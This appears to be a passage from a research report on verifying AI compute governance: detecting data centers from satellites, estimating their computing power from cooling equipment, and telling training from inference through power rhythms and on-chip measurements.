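The best public evidence on small sites comes from an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, reports that the classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every one below. The sample included only four of these smaller sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

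Four misses are weak evidence for a detection threshold. A classifier that finds half of such sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. A perfect score on real data centers also does not show how many factories the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis and that more effort or better intelligence might reveal smaller sites.

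They do offer a physical reason to expect a change near 10 megawatts: the cooling equipment changes. Their analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground | Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
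| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Small condensers on a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar air conditioning |

Large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, and a row of tall towers beside a building that small would be unusual for an office or a shop. For a cluster a tenth that size, a designer would choose air-cooled chillers, which look the same as those on a supermarket. A cluster a hundredth that size fits into a shipping container, including its supporting equipment. Aircraft could take sharper pictures, but these would show the same ordinary equipment.

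The number of places to check rises as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. A steady load of 10 megawatts narrows the search to data centers, cryptocurrency mines and some factories, but millions of ordinary businesses draw 100 kilowatts.

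This argument explains the change better than Clymer's four misses do, but it describes typical designs. The Amazon buildings without visible fans show that a much larger site can lack the signature too. The threshold in chips will also change, because cooling depends on power and newer chips do more calculation per watt, so a 10-megawatt site now holds more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

A detection limit of 10 megawatts is far too high for some proposed rules. The superintelligence treaty proposal would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, running at 40% of its peak 8-bit rate, would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 15 days, and by this analysis a satellite would probably not pick out the building. The same limit would be adequate for a rule aimed only at the largest runs, which need sites that draw ten or a hundred times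 as much power.

### A building stays put

Satellites have more time to find a data center than a methane release. A short release may end before any satellite passes over, and even lasting sources tend to be intermittent. Of the sources that Tanager-1 has detected more than once, only about 30% were emitting on at least half of its visits. A data center takes months or years to build, comes online in stages and then stays in place. If clouds cover it this week, the analyst can wait for a clear day, and old images show when construction began.

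Repeated passes help with methane too, as long as the source lasts. Suppose a leak is active half the time, and a satellite has a 50% chance of detecting it while it is active. Each pass has a 25% chance of detecting the leak, and eight independent passes have a 90% chance of detecting it at least once. The errors come largely from wind, cloud and noise, which change from day to day.

Repeated images of a small data center add little because they are not independent. If a 1-megawatt site resembles a supermarket in the first image, it will resemble one in the eighth. The best opportunity may be during construction, when trenches and heavy electrical equipment are visible, but this doesn't help if the operator moves into an existing building. Data centers are therefore the easier target above about 10 megawatts, where waiting and taking more images solves most of the problems. Below that, searchers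 would need another kind of evidence.

### Blind tests for data center searches

Methane researchers know their miss rates because they can release methane themselves. Nobody will build a 10-megawatt data center just for a test, but hundreds already exist. An organizer could choose regions, identify the data centers in them from utility records or with the owners' help, and give several teams the same images. The teams would mark every site they found, and the organizer would score hits, misses and false positives by size.

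The 2025 methane test suggests some details for a test of data center detection. About a third of the regions should have no data centers, and teams should not know how many do. The images should include similar buildings, such as cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and data centers that do other work. Teams should also say which sites they would report to a government. In the methane test, analysts from the Dutch space research organization SRON noted faint plumes that they could see at the known location but would not have reported in normal operation.

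A useful test could be small. If a team found all 29 sites in a test of one size class, the organizer could be 95% confident that the team's probability of detecting sites of that size was at least 90%. There are plenty of sites above 10 megawatts to draw on. Smaller sites are even more numerous, but their owners have had less reason to announce them, so the organizer would have to work harder to establish the ground truth.

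Secrecy would be harder to arrange than in the desert, because many large sites have been in the news and a team could recognize one from memory. The organizer could use only unpublicized sites, or old images from before the announcements. It could also run the test twice, once with images alone and once with news and permits allowed. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the present success in finding data centers comes from satellites.

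The regions presumed empty would also need checking. To check theirs, Sherwin and colleagues used aircraft more sensitive than any of the satellites to survey the area around the test site, and found no other detectable methane source. The equivalent for data centers would be a search of local electricity records, which requires the utility's cooperation. That is practical in a friendly country, and a test there would still measure how well analysts read images, but it would not establish the miss rate in a country where buildings look different or where someone has disguised them.

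## Measurement: from cooling equipment to computing power

The third premise is that outsiders can measure a plume or a data center once they have found it. Measuring methane means converting an image into an emission rate in kilograms per hour. AI requires two conversions, first from a count of cooling units to computing power in FLOP/s, and then from computing power to the size of a training run in FLOP. Published estimates of computing power appear to be about as accurate as satellite estimates of methane emissions, although researchers have tested them much less. The second conversion has no counterpart for methane and can't be made from images of a building.

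### Kilograms per hour from a plume

A satellite image shows how much excess methane was in the air at one moment. It doesn't directly show how fast the gas was escaping, because a small leak in still air can leave as much methane over a site as a large leak in a strong wind. Varon, Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying methane point sources from fine-scale satellite observations of atmospheric methane plumes*, developed the calculation that most satellite teams now use, the integrated mass enhancement (IME) method:

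$$Q = \frac{U_{\text{eff}}}{L}\times \text{IME}, \qquad \text{IME} = \sum_{j} \Delta\Omega_j A_j, \qquad L = \sqrt{A}$$

$Q$ is the emission rate. $\Delta\Omega_j$ is the excess methane above each square meter of pixel $j$, and $A_j$ is the pixel's area, so the IME is the total mass of excess gas in the plume. $L$ is the plume's length scale, the square root of its total area $A$, and $U_{\text{eff}}$ is an effective wind speed. The ratio $L/U_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the time the gas stays in the visible plume, so the formula divides the mass by the time it took to build up.

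Suppose a plume holds 100 kilograms of excess methane and covers 0.36 square kilometers, and the effective wind speed is 1.5 meters a second. Then $L$ is 600 meters, the gas stays in the plume for about 400 seconds, and the source emits 0.25 kilograms a second, or 900 kilograms an hour.

To add up the gas, an analyst has to decide which pixels belong to the plume. Varon and colleagues compared the block of 25 pixels around each pixel with a sample of clean air upwind, and the pixels where the difference was statistically significant made up the plume mask. The total gets noisier if the mask includes too many pixels and leaves out gas if it includes too few.

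Wind causes more trouble. Weather services report its speed at 10 meters above the ground, but the gas doesn't simply leave at that speed because turbulence spreads the plume in all directions. Varon and colleagues simulated 3,600 snapshots of plumes with known emission rates, used two-thirds of them to work out how the effective speed depends on the 10-meter wind, and tested the result on the rest. With wind measurements from the site, the error was 70 to 170 kilograms an hour plus 5–12% of the emission rate, depending on the instrument. Most sites have no such measurements. Using a global weather database instead added an error of 15–50%, which was largest in light winds, even though light winds make plumes easier to detect.

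In the blind 2022 desert test, which used metered gas, Sherwin and colleagues found that 55% of the estimates were within 50% of the true rate. The worst was more than four times too high. The team from the satellite company Maxar had misinterpreted an outdated library of methane's absorption data, which probably made its estimates 2.3 times too high. Without Maxar's estimates, the share within 50% rises to 63%. An earlier blind test reached 75%, but it included much larger releases.

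The errors partly cancel over many plumes. With Maxar excluded, a line fitted to the estimates had a slope of 0.90, and its uncertainty range included the ideal value of 1. A regulator adding up a hundred plumes can therefore expect a more accurate total than any single estimate would suggest, provided the teams share no mistake like Maxar's.

The teams were also too confident. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 70% of the time. When the organizers supplied wind measurements from the site, the estimates improved on average, but the intervals contained the true rate only 52% of the time.

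Part of the disagreement comes from the analysts' choices. Two teams used the same image from the Chinese satellite Ziyuan 1, and one estimated 1,600 kilograms of methane an hour while the other estimated 700. The supplement to *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* lists 15 teams. Seven converted the wind speed at 10 meters above the ground to an effective speed, six used it unconverted, and two did not say which they did. A common conversion turns a wind speed of 5 meters a second into an effective speed of 2.1. Teams can compensate by defining the plume's length differently, but a team that used a speed and a length that didn't match would be off by more than a factor of two.

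### From fans to chips

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the capacity to remove heat is a good guide to the power available for computing. Epoch AI uses this to estimate the computing power of a data center. Its researchers identify the type of cooling in a satellite image, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter or the floor space each unit takes up. They then estimate each unit's capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For an air-cooled chiller, the model uses the number of fans. Cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, have a separate model.

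The next step converts cooling into electricity:

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n \times k}{o_c}, \qquad P_{\text{facility}} = P_{\text{IT}} \times \text{PUE}_{\text{peak}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cooling units and $k$ is the capacity of each. The cooling overhead $o_c$ accounts for the heat that the units also have to remove from power supplies and lighting. $P_{\text{IT}}$ is the IT power, and multiplying it by the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) gives the power of the whole facility. Unless there is better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. The difference between IT power and facility power matters when comparing sources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical ratio of facility power to IT power at about 1.3, so a site with 130 megawatts of facility power has about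 100 megawatts for its computers and network.

The researchers rarely know which chips a data center contains. They usually infer the type from Epoch AI's separate estimates of which chips each company owned and when, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For example, they assume that a Microsoft data center that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. This method could become circular because some of the ownership estimates are based on data centers. Epoch AI's figures for xAI's chips, for instance, rest on its analysis of xAI's sites. For this step, Epoch AI therefore uses only the ownership data that doesn't depend on its data center analysis.

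With a chip type, the number of chips and their computing power follow:

$$N = \frac{P_{\text{IT}}}{p \times s \times o_{\text{IT}}}, \qquad R = N \times r$$

$N$ is the number of chips, and $p$ is the rated power of each chip. The server overhead $s$ covers the processors, memory and other parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead $o_{\text{IT}}$, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers IT equipment outside those servers. $R$ is the site's peak computing power, and $r$ is the peak computing power of one chip.

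Even $r$, which manufacturers publish, needs some care. Nvidia normally quotes a speed that assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic. Most training runs don't use it, so Epoch AI halves the quoted speed. The speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed because most training runs of the largest models use that format. This gives $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s for an H100, and dividing a site's computing power by that figure gives its H100-equivalents.

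### Google's data center in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with an image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. According to the caption, the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. This almost exactly matches the capacity in a permit document, which specifies a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute.

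The conversion from water to heat is simple. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts:

$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396\ \text{W} \approx 212\ \text{MW}$$

However, the permit covers twice as many towers as appear in the image. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) lists 14 two-cell towers across two buildings, with a flow of 5,160 gallons a minute per cell. The seven towers of one building therefore account for 72,240 gallons a minute, or about 106 megawatts of cooling.

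Either the model overestimated the building by a factor of two, or the 210.5 megawatts are for both buildings and the caption is misleading. The second explanation is much more likely, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the site's entry in its database, lists each building at 79 megawatts of IT power, far too little to need 210 megawatts of cooling.

The backup generators also support the lower cooling estimate. The permit lists 81 large diesel engines for the two buildings. Together they can burn fuel at a rate of about 590 megawatts. At 40% efficiency, which is typical of large diesels, they can supply about 235 megawatts of electricity. That is enough for two buildings with 106 megawatts of cooling each, but not for two with 210. This is only supporting evidence, because Epoch AI warns that operators sometimes install much less backup than a site's peak demand.

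If the figure is for both buildings, the model's estimate is within 1% of the permit's. But the permit gives a nominal rating, and nobody measured the heat. The convention of 3 gallons a minute per ton assumes that the water cools by about 5.6 degrees Celsius in the tower. The heat the tower removes rises and falls with that temperature drop.

Omaha also shows how much depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI gives the first three buildings the same IT power but very different computing power:

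| Building | In operation from | IT power | Computing power added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100-equivalents |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100-equivalents |

Epoch AI estimates that the third building has almost three times the computing power of the first, because it assumes that Google installed newer chips there. Epoch AI expects a fifth building, in 2028, to add about 400,000 H100-equivalents with the same 79 megawatts. Images of the cooling equipment would not show a tenfold difference in computing power. These estimates depend on knowing who owns the chips and when the building opened. An analyst with similar images of an unknown building in a country with no sales data would have to guess its computing power.

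### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140 megawatts. That looks more accurate than the methane results, in which 55–63% of estimates were within 50% of the true rate.

The comparison favors the data center estimates, though, because the methane teams didn't know the true values when they made their estimates, whereas Epoch AI's researchers had reference data. Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it calls its estimates for those near-perfect. In others it has a reference value from another source, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, and the model's results range from 77% to 118% of that value. But the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference data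 after finding larger errors at first, and a model usually fits the cases used to adjust it better than new ones. According to the product specifications, real cooling capacity could be as much as twice the prediction or as little as half, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

The range for a single site can be wider. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, run from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. That range includes the published capacity of 300 megawatts, but its upper end is about two and a half times its lower end.

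Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers initially mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts. Evaporating water carries away far more heat than blowing dry air, so a fan on a condenser provides much less cooling than the same fan on a tower.

The Fairwater error resembles Maxar's mistake with the absorption data. In both cases the analysts read the image with the wrong reference, so counting more carefully would not have helped. Metered releases revealed how far off Maxar was, but the Fairwater researchers had only their sense that 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error of 50% might have looked plausible and gone unnoticed.

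For some buildings, such as Amazon's standard ones without visible fans, the cooling model produces no estimate. Epoch AI then has to rely on other evidence, such as air permits, company statements and the size of the backup generators. The error factor of 1.4 therefore applies only to sites where the researchers have enough information to make an estimate, most of them in a country with public permits, and not to every data center a satellite might find.

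Several kinds of evidence together give a more reliable answer. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of the power per building, drawn from reported figures and its own models of cooling and chips. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Substations can also help. At Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that one substation could supply about 150 megawatts because it was about the same size as another with a published rating, and the local utility's announcements support that estimate.

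Images taken during construction, before the roof goes on, can also show the layout of a data hall in its foundations, and an analyst might use that layout to estimate the number of rows of racks. None of this evidence shows the chips themselves. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number and type of chips and their power use are hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites can't observe the chips, but considers images good enough for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support using images for such estimates, at least where other records are available.

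### From 100 megawatts to a training run

If a data center has an estimated 100 megawatts of IT power and uses H100 chips, it can run about 67,000 of them. An eight-chip Nvidia system draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and IT overhead raises this to just under 1.5 kilowatts. At $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s each, the chips have a combined peak of about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s.

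The total then follows from $C = R \times u \times t$, here with an assumed 40% of the peak for 90 days:

$$C = 1.3\times10^{20} \times 0.4 \times 7.8\times10^{6}\ \text{s} \approx 4\times10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The building, the cooling equipment and the estimated 100 megawatts would be the same whether the chips were all training one model or all answering users' questions, with no training taking place. If they were all training one model, the run would be four times the size of the reporting threshold in President Biden's former executive order.

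| Step | Result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment to IT power | 100 MW | Usually within a factor of 1.4, if the cooling type is right |
| IT power to chips | 67,000 H100s | Depends on the chip type, within the range of chips on sale |
| Chips to peak computing power | $1.3\times10^{20}$ FLOP/s | Small if the chip type and number format are right |
| Peak computing power to total calculation | $4\times10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days | At most $1.0\times10^{27}$, with every chip at its peak throughout |
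| Total calculation to one training run | Anything from 0 to $4\times10^{26}$ FLOP | No lower limit above zero |

The errors in the early steps multiply, but they are bounded. The peak is between $0.9 \times 10^{20}$ and $3.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s if the IT power could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction and the chips could be as efficient as those Epoch AI assumes for Google's third Omaha building. That building has about 2.1 times the computing power per megawatt of a site with H100s. Even with this wide range, an official could conclude that the site is one of the larger ones and probably exceeds the former order's threshold of $10^{20}$ FLOP/s for clusters. A new permit or a better image would narrow the range.

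A better image wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in the last step, because the size of a building doesn't show what share of its computation goes into a single training run. That share could be anything from none to all. If a developer used a quarter of the chips for training and the rest for users, the run would be $10^{26}$ FLOP. With a hundredth of the chips, it would be $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. As the share approaches zero, the ratio of the estimate to the true figure grows without limit. To estimate the share, an analyst needs evidence of what the chips are doing.

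Methane estimates have a similar problem with time, but not with use. In simulations by Varon and colleagues, gas stayed in the visible plume for between 1 and 60 minutes, so an image shows only the recent emission rate. To estimate a month's total, an analyst has to assume how long the release lasted, just as $C$ depends on $t$. The total then needs no further calculation, because every kilogram in it is methane.

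The estimate of computing power is still useful as an upper limit on the size of the training run a site could complete. At 40% of its peak computing power, a site would need about 16,000 H100s and 24 megawatts to complete $10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days. Allowing for error by a factor of 1.4, an analyst could tentatively rule out such a run at a site with an estimated IT power below about 17 megawatts. With chips as efficient as those in the third Omaha building, this threshold falls to about 8 megawatts, which is near the size at which data centers become hard to recognize from above. It would fall further if the run could last longer than 90 days, and a developer could stay below it at each site by splitting the run across several linked sites.

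## Activity: whether a data center is training a model

The fourth premise is that outsiders can tell what activity produced the signal. An analyst who has found a data center, knows that it has electricity, and has estimated its computing capacity fairly well still has to work out whether the chips are training a model, answering users' questions, forecasting the weather or mining cryptocurrency. Satellite heat images can show that the site is running, and perhaps roughly how hard, but they can't distinguish these uses. Electricity records sometimes can, if they are detailed enough, but only grid operators and data center owners have them. The analyst would need instruments inside the building to answer confidently.

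Inference and training both use a forward pass, in which data move through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update distinguishes training most clearly. They expect the chip to spend most of the update waiting for memory, which makes this phase electrically quieter than the others. Satellites cannot observe the update itself, so outsiders need to detect one of its effects at the roof or the power line.

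Operators commonly build AI data centers for either training or inference, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), so the type of site gives a starting guess about whether it is training a model. However, the same building can do both.

### Heat seen from orbit

SatVu, a London company, offers images from HotSat-2, a satellite that records infrared light from warm surfaces. UP42's catalog page, *SatVu*, lists a resolution of 3.5 meters and one visit a day. A large chiller covers only a few pixels at that resolution, so an analyst could tell warm equipment from cold but could not count fans. The catalog's sample image shows a data center in Abilene, Texas, the city where the Stargate site is located.

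In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu tells investors that its images can show when a data center goes live, often days or weeks before any announcement, and which substation units, cooling equipment and generators are under load. Both claims are plausible because this equipment warms up when it runs. SatVu also promises oversight around the clock "regardless of weather", which seems to conflict with UP42's catalog, where cloud is listed as a limitation. Buyers have to accept at least 25% cloud cover on a standard order and can't set a limit on a high-priority order.

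SatVu's main illustration is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the company's earlier satellite photographed a mine there before its camera failed. The image shows how heat can reveal which parts of a site are active, but the heat is not specific to AI, since a bitcoin mine gives it off too.

It is harder to estimate a site's load than to show that it is on. A chiller's temperature depends on the weather and its design as well as on the load, and a cooling tower loses much of its heat through evaporation, which keeps its surfaces fairly cool. Comparing images of one site on similar days is therefore more reliable than comparing two sites. A fair test would resemble the blind methane releases, in which operators would meter their load and withhold the readings until analysts had made their estimates. Neither the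 Rockdale image nor the Abilene one comes with such readings.

Images over time might give a weak hint about how a data center is being used. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly constant load from hour to hour, like that of a large factory, whereas the load from inference varies with user demand through the day and the week. HotSat-2 always passes over a place at about the same local times, so it can't follow the whole daily cycle, but it can take images by day and by night. A site that is much cooler at night, after allowing for the weather, might be serving users. A site that stays equally warm could be training, mining cryptocurrency, or running other work when user demand is low.

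In *Are you secretly training AI?*, a theoretical project from 2024, Cankaya argues more optimistically that an operator might mask one physical sign of large-scale training, but that several together, such as power use, cooling and hardware, make it detectable. This is a good argument for finding large AI facilities, but a weaker one for telling whether they are being used for training or inference. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs at least one sign that is more common in one than in the other, because signs that are equally common in both leave the odds unchanged, however many there are.

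### The rhythm of a training run

The best candidate for a sign of training is a repeated rise and fall in power draw. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, then calculate again. Power draw falls during each pause. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw drops by about 80% within milliseconds. Chips that serve users are less likely to pause together, and Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that inference doesn't create similar patterns.

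Small-scale measurements fit this account. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard et al., 2026) reports power readings taken ten times a second during further training of Llama-2 70B, a language model, on up to 16 machines with four H100s each. The standard deviation of the power rose in proportion to the number of machines. Independent fluctuations would partly cancel out, so the standard deviation would rise only with the square root of the number of machines. The machines' power use evidently rose and fell together, although their common start-up period also contributes to the standard deviation.

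Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describes a yearlong record from the Virginia utility Dominion in which data center power rose and fell about every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook this for a grid stability problem, but the long record showed that the computing work caused it. Another oscillation there, at almost 15 cycles a second, came from the facility's backup power equipment rather than computing, as its owner confirmed. Power measurements can therefore show a workload's rhythm, but an outsider may need the owner's help to identify what caused an oscillation.

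Kimpson and colleagues have worked out how to search for the rhythm of training. They expect about one cycle a second, but the rate drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip. A test that looks for one fixed frequency therefore fails easily. Their method cuts a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then looks for the best slowly changing path through these measurements:

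$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\ldots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,\,j} \;-\; \lambda \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

$N$ is the number of pieces, and $k_j$ is the frequency band that the path occupies in piece $j$. $L$ is the strength of that band relative to the typical band in the same piece, on a logarithmic scale. $\lambda$ is the penalty for each jump between bands. Random noise may produce occasional strong readings, but rarely a path that stays strong throughout, so a high score $V$ is evidence of a persistent rhythm.

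In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from a single five-minute record, with false alarms in 1% of records without a large run. A day contains 288 such records, so a site without a large run would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence from successive records reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection falls to 33%. Even an operator's ordinary records may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster of about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips where the power supplies in each rack average their readings over a second, and the monitoring system logs them only every few seconds.

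All these detection rates come from simulated power records. The training part of the simulation is based on published descriptions of real clusters, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against measurements. They also disagree somewhat with Uptime Institute, because they expect that some kinds of inference, such as answering a huge batch of stored questions, could produce a similar rhythm. A cryptocurrency mine is easier to rule out, since its machines work independently and don't need to pause together. A strong rhythm would therefore be good evidence against mining but weaker evidence against inference.

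### Smoothing and access to the records

The absence of a rhythm in power use is much weaker evidence than its presence, because operators have good reasons to remove it. Large, repeated swings can destabilize the grid and damage equipment. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, and Nvidia cites their work on smoothing power within the chip.

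Other methods use software or energy storage. The operators of the GB200 cluster fill the pauses with dummy calculations, which slows the real work by less than 3%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that this completely removed the training pulses across a very large cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar approach, which the company adopted partly because it was quick to deploy on existing machines. EasyRider is a rack power supply that spreads sudden swings in the power drawn from the grid over tens of seconds. If energy storage smooths the load, a meter between the storage and the chips would still record the rhythm, but that meter has to be on the operator's premises.

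Grid rules also encourage operators to smooth their power use. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits a site's power fluctuations to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles a second, according to Cheerla. The power swings caused by training usually fall in this range. A good meter could still detect a 10-megawatt swing, but an operator who wants a safe margin may remove most of it. As smoothing spreads, power records from outside the site will become less useful for recognizing training, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

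No satellite can supply these records in any case:

| Record | Frequency of readings | Who can get it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat image | About one a day | Anyone who buys it | Which cooling and power equipment is warm |
| Grid control data | About one a second | Grid operator | Load over hours and days, and slower swings |
| Synchrophasor data, from precise grid sensors | 30 or 60 a second | Utility or grid operator | The rhythm of training, unless smoothing removes it |
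| Current probe on a chip | Up to 10 million a second | Inspector with physical access | Training or inference on that chip |

Vercellino and colleagues note that large cloud companies rarely disclose their loads, which they consider commercially sensitive. A regulator could require a domestic utility to hand over its data, but a foreign government would need an agreement or an intelligence service. Cheerla notes that sensors elsewhere on the grid can detect the sudden loss of a large load. That is much less information than a second-by-second record of the site's power draw.

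### Where one training run begins and ends

A training run is often one calculation in one place, as rules on training usually assume, but there are three important exceptions.

**One run can use several sites.** Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across multiple data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such training could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together.

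If the sites work in step, their power should fluctuate in step too. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose an index of how much of the variation at several substations is shared. In the simplest case, with $N$ equally variable substations and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, it is:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}$$

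For three unrelated substations, the index is 0.33. It rises to 0.87 if their correlation is 0.8, and to 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The same calculation shows which substations are taking part in the shared activity. The method separated shared from normal activity in a simulated grid with three AI sites. However, Chaudhary and colleagues assume one reading a second and shared episodes of 10 to 30 seconds. Detecting the one-second rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues expect would require more frequent readings. The method also requires records from all the sites, which one party is unlikely to have if the sites are in different countries.

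**One site can host many runs.** The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a record of 880,000 computing jobs from six months of 2023, which Vercellino and colleagues describe as a mixture of initial training, further training and inference. When a site runs such a mixture, an observer can infer little about its largest run from its total power use, as in the 100-megawatt example. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the method still found the main run when that run made up only a fifth of the AI load, but detecting a run's rhythm doesn't show how much computation it performs.

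Energy use doesn't settle the amount either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power of a machine as

$$P = rF + P_0$$

where $F$ is the rate of calculation, $r$ the energy per operation and $P_0$ the power that goes to everything else. A meter measures only $P$. Since $r$ varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, the same energy can correspond to very different amounts of calculation. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they estimate that even a perfect meter could, in the worst case, leave room for undeclared work equal to 1.16 times what the machine can do in the declared format. With much more information, including the ability to repeat the declared work under the same conditions, a verifier could reduce this to about 0.06.

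**Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference.** Developers use it to improve a model they have already trained on a large body of text. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take much of the compute. When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning on its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster at the scale of the model's initial training.

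Suppose such a run uses $10^{26}$ FLOP, three-quarters of it to produce attempts. An inspector who counts only the chips that update parameters would report $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, even with perfect instruments, because the gap comes from how the run is defined. A rule therefore has to state whether the inference that produces attempts counts toward the run. If it does, inspectors also have to find out where the outputs went, because the same kind of output could go to a user or back into training.

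The published experiments don't yet show how well detectors handle reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference and several forms of conventional training. If some chips generate the attempts and others update the model, a probe on the first group would correctly detect inference but wouldn't show that it was part of training. Large batches of attempts might also have the training-like rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues expect from batch inference.

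### What inspectors would measure inside

Training is much easier to tell from inference when measurements are taken close to the chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed how to do this as an unsolved question in 2024, and experiments in 2026 partly answered it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, memory use and power. The method was about 98% accurate, but software under the operator's control reports the readings, so an inspector would have to trust that software.

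Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Their method used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on previously unseen models. They tested it on one chip, and an inspector would need physical access to every chip monitored. Operators can lower the detection rates by disguising their training, though this usually makes it slower or less efficient.

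Another approach is to record the work that an operator has declared and flag anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on an H200 with a small model. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training inserted among the inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This result depends on a complete recording of the declared work. Some gaps in the recording made the monitor raise alarms constantly during permitted activity. Others made it stop raising alarms and miss all the training. Inspectors can check for this second failure by running a known sample of training. The working monitor flagged all of the sample, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

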